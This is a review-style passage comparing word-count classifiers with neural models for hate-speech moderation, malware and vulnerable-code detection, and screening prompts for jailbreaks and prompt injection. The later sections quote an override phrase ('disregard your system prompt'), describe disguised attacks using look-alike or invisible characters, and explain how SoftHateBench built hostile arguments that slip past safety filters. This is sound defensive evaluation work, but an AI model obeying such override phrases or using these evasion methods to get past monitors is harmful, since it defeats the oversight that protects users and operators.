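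The false positive rate of *Baszta*'s neural model depends heavily on where the harmless text comes from. With the same thresholds, the model flagged 5.5% of the safe texts in its validation data and 85.5% of the comments that moderators had left up on Wykop.pl, a Polish social media site full of profanity and insults. This neural encoder thus has the weakness that people expect of a word list. Sójka, a rival Polish classifier trained on crowd-labelled text, flagged 23.0% of the same comments and had a higher F1. *Baszta*'s model was trained to detect harmful language wherever it appears, but the task was to predict what moderators remove.

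HateCheck, a test suite from 2021, tests these weaknesses one at a time. It has 3,728 short English test cases in 29 categories, many made by inserting the names of seven protected groups into fixed templates. Some harmless cases negate a hateful statement, quote one to condemn it, mention a group neutrally, or contain a slur that members of the group have reclaimed. Quoting a hateful statement to condemn it repeats all its words, so a word counter has the same difficulty as the early spam filter that flagged "Check out this spam" along with the forwarded message.

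Language models had trouble with such cases too. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama-3 wrongly flagged about 94% of the quotations that condemned hate, 71% of the reclaimed slurs and 37% of the negated statements. It flagged only 8% of neutral mentions of a group and 6% of harmless profanity. Mistral and Flan-T5, two other language models, also did worst on quotations, with error rates of 77% and 85%. Llama-3 largely avoided the simplest shortcut, reacting to the mere name of a group, but it still had trouble distinguishing hateful language from mentions of it.

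Newer models do much better overall. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current language models on HateCheck in September 2026. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless cases, ranged from 0.953 to 0.966, which means each model flagged at most about 9% of the harmless cases. HateCheck has been public for five years, so the models may have seen it in training.

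Offensive words don't fully explain the remaining errors. Wang and Song compared errors across groups using 421 templates in which only the group's name changed. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 did not classify "I really can't stand women like you" as hateful, although it did when the sentence named any other group. The models' explanations for such misses tended to describe the statement as personal dislike or as a remark about one individual. Adding a definition of hate speech that explicitly covers sex did not close the gap. Differences between groups in false alarms came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups, and mostly disappeared once the templates were identical.

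In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested reclaimed slurs more thoroughly, using 300 social media posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. They compared the majority judgement with the output of Perspective, four moderation systems and four general-purpose models, most of them a couple of years old. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, and only two systems were more accurate than a rule that always answers "reclaimed". Both needed definitions in the prompt. WildGuard, a guard model designed for requests to language models, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

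Instructions can reduce false alarms without improving a model's ability to tell reclaimed language from derogatory language. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, that reclaimed language was allowed, its F1 on reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its toxicity scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the instruction worked largely like a higher threshold. Some disagreement with the annotators may be unavoidable for any model that sees only the text, because the annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group, and a short post often doesn't reveal that.

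### Hate without the usual words

If offensive vocabulary provides so much of the signal, removing it should hurt word-counting models most. Writers can disguise offensive words or make a hostile argument without them. Published tests of these cases focus on neural models, so they show how hard the cases are for deep models but not how much worse a word-counting model would do.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*, studied disguised hate speech in Chinese. They used the original posts, a version with some words replaced by emoji, and a version with some words replaced by homophones. On each version, they fine-tuned four encoders of about 100 million parameters, trained small classifiers on the activations of a seven-billion-parameter language model, and prompted language models directly. The table gives F1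 in percent, with the best encoder and the better of the two activation-based methods for each version.

| Method | Original | Emoji | Homophones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned encoder | 89.4 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| Best classifier on activations | 82.1 | 78.5 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.6 | 75.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 65.9 | 61.5 | 59.3 |

The encoders scored highest on every version, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to their reading each word using the text on both sides of it. But most of their lead was already there on the undisguised posts, where they beat GPT-4o by almost ten points. Replacing words with homophones lowered the best encoder's score by 4.7 points, the activation-based classifier's by 5.7, GPT-4o's by 5.5 and Qwen's by 6.6, so the figures do not show that encoders are especially good at recognising disguised words. The encoders' lead probably has much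 to do with training on labelled examples, which the prompted models did not get.

The encoders also trained on the same kind of disguise used in the test. If a homophone regularly replaces a particular slur, a model can learn it from labelled posts as a new offensive word. A classifier on character n-grams might do this well, but the comparison has no word-counting baseline. It also has no fine-tuned language model and no disguise that was absent from training. It therefore supports fine-tuning a small encoder when labelled examples of the current disguises are available, but does not show what happens when the disguises change.

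Results from other languages and newer models suggest that the ranking is not fixed. *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that prompted language models could outperform three fine-tuned encoders at detecting offensive Danish. Light fine-tuning improved the language models substantially further. HIPPO's results point the same way for English. However, HIPPO was trained only in English and did poorly on slurs in HateCheck's other languages. It handled harmless cases in those languages almost perfectly, so the failure was largely in transferring vocabulary.

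Some abuse contains no offensive words. On a Polish cyberbullying benchmark, Sójka reached an F1 of only 0.088 at its default threshold because its hate score rarely rose for bullying without slurs. Refitting the threshold raised its F1 to 0.438, still below the 0.671 of *Baszta*'s neural model. However, the neural model had an advantage because its training data included other material from the corpus behind the benchmark. The researchers removed exact copies but not near-duplicates.

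In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) built 4,745 hostile arguments that avoid toxic language. They started with openly hateful posts and used a language model to extract each post's conclusion, for example that a town should expel a certain group. A search procedure then worked backwards to two innocent-sounding premises that support the conclusion. In this example, the premises are that groups which increase crime harm the community and that this group increases crime in the town. The finished text contains only the premises, and readers draw the conclusion themselves. Fine-tuned encoders, general-purpose language models and guard models all detected these arguments less reliably than open hate.

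Part of that drop follows from how the benchmark was built, because the search kept only arguments that a safety filter had missed. It is also debatable whether a monitor should flag every such text, since someone could state the same premises sincerely in a discussion of crime. But detection improved significantly when Su and colleagues supplied the missing steps of the argument, which suggests that the models had often failed to infer the hostile conclusion.

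## Why do linear models keep up in malware detection?

A program's files contain many names that a classifier can treat as words. An Android app must declare the permissions it requests, such as permission to send text messages. Its code names the API calls it makes, which are requests to the operating system for services such as reading the phone's identification number. The code may also contain the network addresses the app contacts. A detector can extract all these strings without running the app.

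### Permissions and API calls as words

Drebin, a malware detector from 2014, is a linear SVM that uses binary features, each recording whether an app contains a particular string. This is a bag of words without the counts. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) found more than two million such features in a large collection of apps. Keeping only the 10,000 with the largest weights hardly changed Drebin's results.

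DeepDrebin, from 2017, gives the same features to a neural network. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with a single hidden layer of 200 neurons between the features and the output. Each neuron computes its own weighted sum of the features and passes it through a nonlinear function, which lets the network respond to combinations of features. For example, sending text messages is normal in a messaging app but suspicious in a torch app, where it may be a way to run up charges on a premium-rate number. A linear model can only give a negative weight to strings typical of messaging apps, which lowers the malware score of every app that contains them, while a network can learn to lower the score only for those that also send messages.

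DeepDrebin is small by current standards and, unlike the encoders used for text, has had no pretraining. Both detectors take as input only which strings occur, so comparing them tests whether combining these features nonlinearly helps, but not whether analysing what the code does would help.

### Random and time-ordered tests

Papers on malware detection have reported F1 scores of 0.99 and higher. Kan and colleagues argue that unrealistic tests inflate such scores, and they set three rules for a realistic test. Every training app must be older than every test app. The harmless and malicious apps in each test period must date from the same time. The share of malware in the test data must match the share in actual use, which they put at about 10% for Android in the years they studied.

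Their collection has 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as harmless if none did. They trained both detectors on the apps from 2014 and tested them on each of the following 48 months without retraining. To summarise the monthly scores, they introduced a measure called area under time (AUT), which for N months is

AUT = [½ F1(1) + F1(2) + … + F1(N − 1) + ½ F1(N)] / (N − 1)

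This is an average in which the first and last months count half as much as the others. The table compares it with the F1 from ten-fold cross-validation, which randomly splits the apps into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine.

| Test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Random split (cross-validation) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| First year after training | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Second year | 0.51 | 0.55 |
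| Third year | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Fourth year | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All four years | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The two detectors practically tie on the random split. They also tie over the four years as a whole, at a score about 40% lower, though which one scores higher varies during that period. The original TESSERACT study covered a shorter period and found the neural network more robust. Kan and colleagues withdrew that claim after testing on more years.

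Elsewhere they give F1 scores of 0.47 for Drebin, the linear model, and 0.36 for DeepDrebin on what appears to be the same time-ordered split. This wide gap is doubtful because, if Drebin's 0.47 is right, the error counts they publish for that split imply about 0.45 for DeepDrebin. The ranking also depends on tuning. When they adjusted the share of malware in the training data to suit each detector, the four-year average rose to 0.51 for Drebin and 0.53 for DeepDrebin. These differences are too small to rank either detector above the other.

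### What inflates the scores

Random splits help both detectors because malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split usually puts members of the same family in both the training and test data, so a detector only has to recognise near-duplicates of programs it was trained on. If family members share a few unusual strings, a linear model can do this about as well as a network. In real use, new families keep appearing, and the linear model may not have learned weights for their strings.

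The share of malware in the test data can have an even larger effect. In one experiment, Kan and colleagues trained the detectors on data that was 90% malware and kept the time-ordered split. Both detectors had an F1 of 0.39 when 10% of the test data was malware, but Drebin scored 0.80 and DeepDrebin 0.84 when 90% was. The same detectors had higher precision in the second test.

If the malware in a collection is older than the harmless apps, a detector can also separate the two by looking for API calls that did not exist when the malware was written. The spam filter trained on mail of different ages similarly learned to recognise new messages.

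Finally, malicious and harmless apps often come from different places. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) examined AndroZoo, the archive from which many researchers take their apps, in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. About 80% of its apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten antivirus engines come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who samples from the archive without regard to origin will therefore get harmless apps mostly from Google Play and malware mostly from Chinese stores.

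Arp and colleagues trained a linear SVM on Drebin's features, using 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from two Chinese stores. They then replaced the malware with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. F1 fell from 0.970 to 0.886, and the share of malware that the detector missed rose from 3.6% to 15.4%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com, which suggests that the detector had partly learned to recognise the store. Malware on Google Play may also be better disguised, since it has already got past Google's checks, and this could explain some of the drop.

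Problems like these are common. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three methodological pitfalls in every one. Unrepresentative data at least partly affected 90% of the papers. In 73%, training at least partly used information that would not be available in practice. A frequent mistake was computing TF-IDF weights on the whole dataset, including the test set.

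The labels are uncertain too. *TESSERACT* (2018) notes that antivirus engines sometimes change their verdicts, so an app labeled harmless today may be labeled malware later. Kan and colleagues left out apps with one to three detections, about 9% of the archive, which probably made the task easier for both detectors. The choice of dataset can also matter a great deal. In *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) found striking differences in detector performance between two widely used Android collections from the same period.

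### Detectors with monthly retraining

Few companies would leave a detector unchanged for four years. Active learning is more realistic. Each month, analysts label the apps the detector was least certain about, and the developer retrains it. *Benchmarking Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Caragea and colleagues, 2025) compares several detectors under this arrangement, using two time-ordered collections with about 10% malware. The table gives the average F1, in percent, for the smallest and largest numbers of labels per month.

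| Detector | 2012–2018 apps, 50 labels | 2012–2018 apps, 400 labels | 2019–2021 apps, 50 labels | 2019–2021 apps, 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 87.7 | 89.0 | 63.4 | 74.1 |
| Plain neural network | 83.8 | 89.3 | 59.5 | 73.7 |
| Random forest | 89.0 | 93.1 | 61.9 | 64.3 |
| CatBoost | 90.4 | 93.9 | 83.8 | 82.2 |
| Enc+MLP | 89.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 | 85.8 |

Enc+MLP is a more elaborate neural network that learns to give apps from the same malware family similar representations before it classifies them. Random forest and CatBoost both combine many decision trees, each of which produces an output by applying a series of tests to the features. A random forest trains its trees separately and averages their outputs. CatBoost uses gradient boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier trees and the final score is the sum of their outputs. Boosted trees are shallow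 in that they do not learn layers of representations, but they are not linear, because a tree can check whether an app sends text messages and use the result to determine what it checks next.

Across both collections and all four labelling budgets, the linear SVM beat the plain neural network in seven of eight comparisons. It lost to Enc+MLP, the best neural network, in all eight, by as much as 16 points on the newer apps. CatBoost, which uses boosted trees on simple features, beat Enc+MLP in seven of the eight. Scores on the older collection may be high partly because its malware and harmless apps come mostly from different archives.

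The linear model did worse on more recent apps. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) trained ten detectors on apps from 2021, gave each 400 new labels a month, and measured their performance from July 2022 to December 2024. All ten used the same 10,000 Drebin features. The linear model, Drebin, had an average F1 of 30.4%, compared with 38.5% for DeepDrebin and 37.8% for a random forest. The best detector, DRMD, reached 43.5%. Every detector lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 per month over the 30 months.

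DeepDrebin's eight-point lead over Drebin may be partly due to its training data. It retrained on at most the latest 5,000 labelled apps, which may have helped it adapt, whereas Drebin retrained on every labelled app since 2021. However, the random forest also retrained on every app and came close to DeepDrebin, which suggests that much of the gap comes from the ability to combine features, and that this ability doesn't require a neural network.

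How a researcher trains a neural network can matter as much as the choice between a network and a linear model. Herzog and colleagues' DeepDrebin scored 89.7% on the 2012–2018 collection with 50 labels a month, six points above the plain network in the table and two above the linear SVM. The test months differ slightly, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

The definition of malware can matter more than the choice of detector. Herzog and colleagues counted an app as malware if two antivirus engines flagged it. McFadden and colleagues, who developed DRMD, used an earlier version of the same collection, which ends in 2023 and requires four detections. With 400 labels a month, DRMD averaged 77.4% on that version, compared with 43.5% in the later test by Herzog and colleagues. DRMD is trained by reinforcement learning, with larger rewards for correct verdicts on malware and on newer apps,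 but this gained it less than two points over the best of three simpler detectors, which averaged 75.6%. The three were Drebin, DeepDrebin and DRMD's own network trained in the ordinary way, and McFadden and colleagues don't identify which did best.

### Detectors that read the code

DetectBERT, which applies a pretrained language model to a readable form of an app's code, scored within 0.01 of simpler models that use string features. In the original evaluation, it had an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.96 for Drebin. When Liu and colleagues ran simpler models on the same data with 2,919 string features, a linear SVM scored 0.96, a random forest 0.97 and CatBoost 0.98.

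These scores are too close to rank the models. For every model that Liu and colleagues added, recall equals accuracy, which suggests that they averaged over both classes, whereas the original figures seem to describe malware only. They also chose the number of features that worked best, possibly using the test data. The test was easy because it was not time-ordered and 39% of the apps were malware, so almost any reasonable detector does well on it.

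Liu and colleagues ran a second, harder comparison using only apps from Google Play, so no model could identify malware by the store it came from. Malware made up 6% of the apps. They trained each model on older apps and tested it on newer ones. CapsGNN, a neural network, used a graph of the order in which an app's instructions can run, along with permissions and other features. The simpler models used 471 permissions, API calls and similar features. CapsGNN did no better than a random forest or CatBoost on apps from early 2018 to mid-2019. It did better than both in most test periods after late 2019, which suggests that the structure of the code helps when apps are changing quickly. Training on the largest training set took 20 hours for CapsGNN and 89 seconds for the random forest.

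*LAMD* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, to analyse apps. An entire app is too long for the model, so the system first finds API calls that could access or transmit private data. It then traces backwards through the code to collect the instructions that affect each call. The model summarises these fragments, infers each call's purpose, and then judges whether the whole app is malicious. The table gives F1 in percent on three test sets, each further from the training data than the last.

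| Detector | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 81.3 | 73.6 | 61.6 |
| DeepDrebin | 71.9 | 69.2 | 66.1 |
| LAMD | 90.2 | 90.2 | 89.9 |

Drebin started nine points ahead of DeepDrebin and ended almost five points behind. Its false positive rate rose from 0.4% to 4.4%, while DeepDrebin's stayed below 1%. LAMD, which uses GPT-4o-mini, hardly changed, but that model's training data ran until October 2023 and could have included reports about the malware in the tests.

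Qian and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison. They tested LAMD on apps from the last two months of 2023, and the other detectors on apps from the first two months after their own training data ended. LAMD scored 85.7%, Drebin 83.7% and DeepDrebin 79.8%. LAMD missed less malware than Drebin (14.3% against 22.0%) but wrongly flagged more harmless apps (1.9% against 0.4%). Because the two sets of apps differ, the two-point gap between LAMD and Drebin means little. The language model's clearest advantage is over a linear detector whose training data is years old. LAMD costs about 20 cents per app, so an operator with fresh labels might prefer to retrain the linear model.

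### Windows programs

Research on Windows malware has similarly compared designed features with raw input. In 2018 Anderson and Roth released EMBER, a dataset of features from 1.1 million Windows programs. The features include how often each byte value occurs, what the file's headers contain and which library functions the program imports. They trained gradient-boosted trees on these features with default settings and compared the trees with MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes and has to learn useful patterns by itself. The trees had an AUC of about 0.999 and MalConv about 0.998.

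The result supports designed features more than linear models, because boosted trees can combine features in ways a linear classifier cannot. Analysts used years of experience to decide what to extract from a Windows file, while MalConv had to learn useful features from its training data. Both scores are also so close to perfect that neither model could show much of an advantage. Kan and colleagues found that performance declines less over time on Windows malware than on Android malware, so a good score on older files may predict later performance somewhat better for Windows.

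### Simple baselines for network attacks and vulnerable code

Arp and colleagues also used simple baselines to check whether particular benchmarks were difficult enough to justify a neural network. Kitsune detects network attacks with an ensemble of neural networks that processes 115 features per packet. Its benchmark includes a recording of the Mirai malware spreading among household devices. The baseline looked only at the number of packets in a ten-second window. It raised an alarm when that number fell outside the range

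Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) to Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

where Q1 and Q3 are the quartiles of the packet counts in normal traffic. At an FPR of 0.1%, the baseline caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The attack changed the traffic volume so obviously that the recording could not show whether Kitsune's complexity was useful. A quieter attack would probably defeat the baseline.

Detecting vulnerable source code is a closer parallel to text classification, because code is made of words and symbols in a meaningful order. VulDeePecker uses a recurrent neural network, which reads a code snippet one token at a time, to find errors such as writing more data into a memory buffer than it can hold. Arp and colleagues compared it with a linear SVM on sequences of three tokens, using a dataset of 39,757 snippets, 26% of them labelled vulnerable. The two had almost the same AUC (0.986 for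 the SVM and 0.984 for VulDeePecker), but at an FPR of 2.9% the SVM caught 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets and VulDeePecker 81.8%. The SVM also had about one-eighteenth as many parameters.

Arp and colleagues concluded that the network was probably combining telltale tokens, not following the logic of the code. They found that some buffer sizes occurred almost only in harmless snippets. A size of 32, for example, appeared 116 times, 115 of them in harmless snippets. This shortcut may not explain much of the network's performance, because VulDeePecker replaces numbers with placeholders before classifying a snippet. But the replacement also hides how large a buffer is, and VulDeePecker cuts each snippet to 50 tokens, which can remove the text that the program copies into the buffer. For some snippets, even an expert could not tell from what remains whether the data fits, so a correct answer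 must come from a lucky guess or some other regularity in the dataset.

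## Do word counts match trained models at screening prompts for attacks?

Prompts lack the headers of an email or the permission list of an app, so a lexical monitor has only the wording to work from. Word counts still did very well in early results. In *MoJE*, Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues (2024) built a jailbreak filter from word counts that caught 90% of the attacks in their test data, while two released neural detectors caught 57% and 36%. When later studies trained word-count models and neural networks on the same prompts, the networks usually did better on attacks from familiar sources, but both kinds of model often flagged harmless prompts about security.

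### Early filters built from word counts

MoJE stands for "mixture of jailbreak experts". Each of its four experts is a small classifier trained on all the harmless prompts and one collection of attacks, such as attempts to extract a password in an online game. The features are counts of single words and punctuation marks. An expert is either a logistic regression or a set of boosted trees, whichever did better in validation. MoJE flags a prompt if any expert gives it an attack probability of at least 0.5.

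A single logistic regression trained on all four collections did almost as well as MoJE. It caught 89.9% of the attacks with a precision of 91.2%, while MoJE caught 90.4% with a precision of 96.6%.

The comparison with the released detectors was unfair because MoJE was trained on part of each collection and tested on the rest, while Llama Guard and ProtectAI's fine-tuned DeBERTa had been trained on other data. Cornacchia and colleagues concede that such comparisons can lack rigour, since the makers of the released detectors have not disclosed their training data. On three attack collections that MoJE had not been trained on, it caught 7%, 0% and 0% of the attacks, while Llama Guard caught 84%, 85% and 78%. After the researchers trained a new expert for each collection, MoJE caught 94%, 60% and 47%. Adding an expert is quick, but someone must first notice and label the new attacks.

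Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025) report an even more lopsided result for TF-IDF with a linear SVM in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*. They collected 30,937 prompts, two-thirds of them attacks, and held out just over 2,000 for testing. The SVM's accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 35.1% for the guard model ShieldGemma. This comparison was also unfair, because ShieldGemma had not been trained on this data and Google designed it to recognise harmful content such as hate speech, not attempts to override instructions.

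The results are easy to misread because Rao and colleagues treat "harmless" as the positive class. The SVM blocked 96.5% of the attacks and 13% of the harmless prompts, while ShieldGemma blocked 4.6% of the attacks and 2.3% of the harmless prompts. In their discussion, Rao and colleagues reverse this, describing ShieldGemma as blocking most inputs and the SVM as rarely blocking harmless ones. Blocking 13% of harmless prompts is a high rate for a monitor that screens every prompt. If 1% of prompts were attacks, only about one in fourteen blocked prompts would be an attack.

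The value of the filter also depends on the model behind it. When Rao and colleagues sent 1,456 attacks through two other filters, 719 got past them, but only 15 of those succeeded against gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the SVM added, 51 got through and none succeeded. The SVM therefore prevented about 15 successful attacks out of 1,456, but it also blocked 13% of harmless prompts. It would be more useful in front of a more vulnerable model.

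### A comparison on the same training data

PIDS-Bench is a much fairer test. Shire and Kim trained TF-IDF with logistic regression, DistilBERT and DeBERTa on the same 27,093 prompts, 53% of them attacks. The attacks came from public datasets and from templates, and the harmless prompts came mostly from public collections of instructions, reworded by GPT-4o-mini. All rewordings of a prompt went into the same split, so the models could not score well by recognising paraphrases of their training data. The neural results are averages over five training runs.

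| Test | TF-IDF + logistic regression | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, held-out prompts | 0.966 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| F1, held-out prompts not made from templates | 0.947 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| FPR, held-out prompts | 5.1% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Recall, disguised attacks | 0.965 | 0.988 | 0.987 |
| F1, specialised domains | 0.951 | 0.889 | 0.960 |

On the held-out prompts, the word counter's F1 is only about two points below DeBERTa's, but it flags four times as many harmless prompts. Shire and Kim calculate that DeBERTa's precision would be 43% if 1% of prompts were attacks. The word counter's published scores imply about 16% at the same rate. The overall F1 also understates the gap because nearly a quarter of the held-out prompts come from templates and are so uniform that both models score above 0.99 on them. On the remaining prompts, DeBERTa leads by 3.6 points.

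The disguised attacks replace letters with digits or look-alike characters, or insert invisible characters. The training data contained the same kinds of disguise, so the high recall doesn't show how well any of the models would detect attacks that use a new kind.

The domain test covers medicine, law, finance and computer code. Its harmless texts come from specialised collections, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks in the vocabulary of each field. The word counter scored six points higher than DistilBERT and only one point lower than DeBERTa. Most of its lead over DistilBERT came from code, where it caught 91.6% of the attacks compared with DistilBERT's 43.5%. DistilBERT's recall on code also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points. In medicine and finance, both models were nearly perfect. In law, both caught almost all the attacks but flagged about a quarter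 of the harmless texts, which came from cases at the European Court of Human Rights.

A pretrained network therefore doesn't necessarily handle unfamiliar vocabulary better than a word counter. But DeBERTa had the highest F1 in this test, so the result may reflect a weakness of DistilBERT more than a strength of word counts.

The word counter's weights also suggest that the data made the task easier. Its largest weights in favour of "attack" are on "and", "the" and "you". None of these words has much to do with attacking a language model, so the word counter has probably learned a difference in style between the sources of the two classes. The neural models could have used the same difference, but their weights are much harder to inspect.

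### Harmless prompts about security

To test for over-defense, Shire and Kim assembled 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks. They took 872 from public collections of prompts and conversations, chosen by topics such as security and system prompts. They wrote the other 600 themselves, using attack-like language but not trying to manipulate a model. Two annotators independently checked a sample of 200 and disagreed about whether one of them was harmless. The table shows the share of prompts that each model flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

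| Harmless prompts | TF-IDF + logistic regression | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,472 | 41% | 47% | 38% |
| From public collections | 46% | 46% | 31% |
| Written by the researchers | 33% | 48% | 48% |

Overall, the word counter's figure falls between those of the two networks. DeBERTa flagged 15 percentage points fewer of the public prompts than the word counter did, but 15 points more of the researchers' own. The public prompts are probably closer to what a deployed monitor would receive, which favours DeBERTa. None of these figures estimates the FPR on ordinary traffic, because most people do not ask about system prompts.

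The word counter mistakes some harmless prompts for attacks because they contain words it weights heavily. Apart from very common words, those with the largest weights include "tool", "internal", "disregard", "system" and "guidelines". About 23% of the harmless public prompts contain words associated with overriding instructions, and 39% refer to systems, tools or context. The word counter gave an attack probability of 0.72 to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky, and 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking.

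Shire and Kim also tested a fixed list of keyword rules for instruction overrides, attempts to extract the system prompt, role-play and encoding tricks. The rules caught 3.5% of the attacks in the held-out prompts and flagged none of the harmless prompts there, but they flagged 23% of the harmless security prompts. So in these data, stock attack phrases are more common in harmless discussion of attacks than in actual attacks. An operator who blocked well-known attack phrases might mostly block people asking about security.

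Phrasing matters as well as vocabulary. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts that contain explicit instructions, such as to act as a character or run a script, and 25% of the others. When the researchers reformatted harmless security prompts, for example by putting a line resembling a system prompt in front, each of the three models flagged about 80% of them. A monitor that reads documents or tool outputs would often receive text in such formats, though these transformations are artificial and nobody has measured how common they are in real traffic.

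Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32% of the harmless security prompts a score of at least 0.9 and 63% a score of at most 0.1, with few in between. Shire and Kim found no threshold for any model that kept F1 on the held-out prompts at 0.95 or higher while flagging no more than 10% of the harmless public prompts. The lowest flagging rates that met the F1 requirement were 24% for the word counter, 28% for DistilBERT and 23% for DeBERTa, so the word counter nearly matched the best network on this measure.

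The word counter's best threshold is the same in every training run, because logistic regression always reaches the same solution on the same data. DeBERTa's best threshold varied widely between runs, but this had little effect on its F1, because so many of its scores are near 0 or 1 that quite different thresholds lead to the same decisions. In practice, developers should reset a network's threshold after each training run.

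Training data may affect over-defense more than architecture does. ProtectAI's detector is also a DeBERTa model, but it flagged 8% of the harmless public prompts, compared with 31% for the DeBERTa trained on PIDS-Bench. It also caught fewer attacks (86%) and flagged 41% of the prompts the researchers wrote, so part of the difference may come from a default threshold that is stricter for these data.

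### Adding harmless examples to the training data

An obvious remedy for over-defense is to train on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Shire and Kim added 419 such prompts, written similarly to their 600 test prompts, and retrained both networks.

| Harmless test prompts flagged | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 48% | 1.2% | 48% | 0.1% |
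| From public collections | 46% | 39% | 31% | 31% |

The training almost eliminated false positives on the researchers' own prompts but did not change DeBERTa's false positives on public ones. DistilBERT's smaller improvement on the public prompts could be due to chance, since it varied a lot across the five runs. F1 stayed the same on the held-out prompts but fell in the specialised domains, by 1.3 points for DeBERTa and 2.7 for DistilBERT.

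The networks probably learned to recognise how Shire and Kim write harmless security prompts, rather than the difference between discussing an attack and attempting one. If they had tested only on their own prompts, the problem would have seemed solved. Adding more prompts of the same kind would probably not help, because the rate on public prompts showed no clear trend as the number of added prompts grew from 100 to 419. Adding harmless prompts from public collections might work better, but they did not try it.

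The researchers also did not retrain the word counter with the extra prompts. To stop flagging harmless prompts that contain "disregard", a linear model like this one would have to lower the word's weight, which would also lower the scores of attacks that contain it. It could still do well on the researchers' own prompts if those prompts had other words in common.

### How the best model changes with the test

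Akinrele and Gowda also trained every model on the same data, but used only 694 prompts. They repeated the experiment with three different selections of training prompts and tested each model on three outside collections. The first combines harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The second, called the hard negatives, combines injection attacks with harmless NotInject prompts that contain words typical of attacks. The third contains attacks and harmless prompts from the company Qualifire.

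| Test prompts | TF-IDF, macro-F1 | RoBERTa, macro-F1 | DeBERTa, macro-F1 | TF-IDF, recall at 1% FPR | RoBERTa, recall at 1% FPR | DeBERTa, recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| HarmBench and Alpaca | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Hard negatives | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Qualifire | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

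The word counter was far behind on familiar sources and on the HarmBench test, but on the hard negatives it had the best macro-F1 and a higher AUC than DeBERTa (0.92 against 0.88). DeBERTa still caught more attacks there at an FPR of 1%. Neither lead is reliable, because DeBERTa's recall on the hard negatives at an FPR of 5% averaged 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.37 across the three training selections.

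Surprisingly, a word counter did well on harmless prompts full of attack words. Akinrele and Gowda attribute this to lexical patterns specific to the dataset, and another of their experiments suggests that these patterns were not the obvious attack phrases. When they added features that record whether a prompt contains wording such as an instruction to disregard the rules, macro-F1 rose slightly on familiar sources, from 0.60 to 0.64, but fell on the hard negatives, from 0.81 to 0.62. The plain word counter may have done well on the hard negatives because it relied less on well-known attack phrases than on other differences between the two collections.

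This would also explain why the word counter in PIDS-Bench flagged so many harmless security prompts. It trained on nearly forty times as many prompts as Akinrele and Gowda used, including thousands of explicit attempts to override instructions, so it probably gave "disregard" a large weight. Many of the attacks in their training set were plain requests for something harmful.

The word counter's small lead in macro-F1 on the Qualifire prompts is misleading. The networks were better at ranking attacks above harmless prompts, with AUCs of 0.84 for RoBERTa and 0.82 for DeBERTa, compared with 0.74 for the word counter. They scored lower on macro-F1 because thresholds chosen on 149 validation prompts from other sources did not suit this collection. At an FPR of 1%, none of the three models caught more than 10% of the attacks.

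The amount of training data probably matters too. With 694 training prompts, the word counter's AUC on familiar sources was 0.90 and DeBERTa's was 0.99, whereas in PIDS-Bench both exceeded 0.99. The prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but a pretrained network should have its greatest advantage when labelled examples are scarce.

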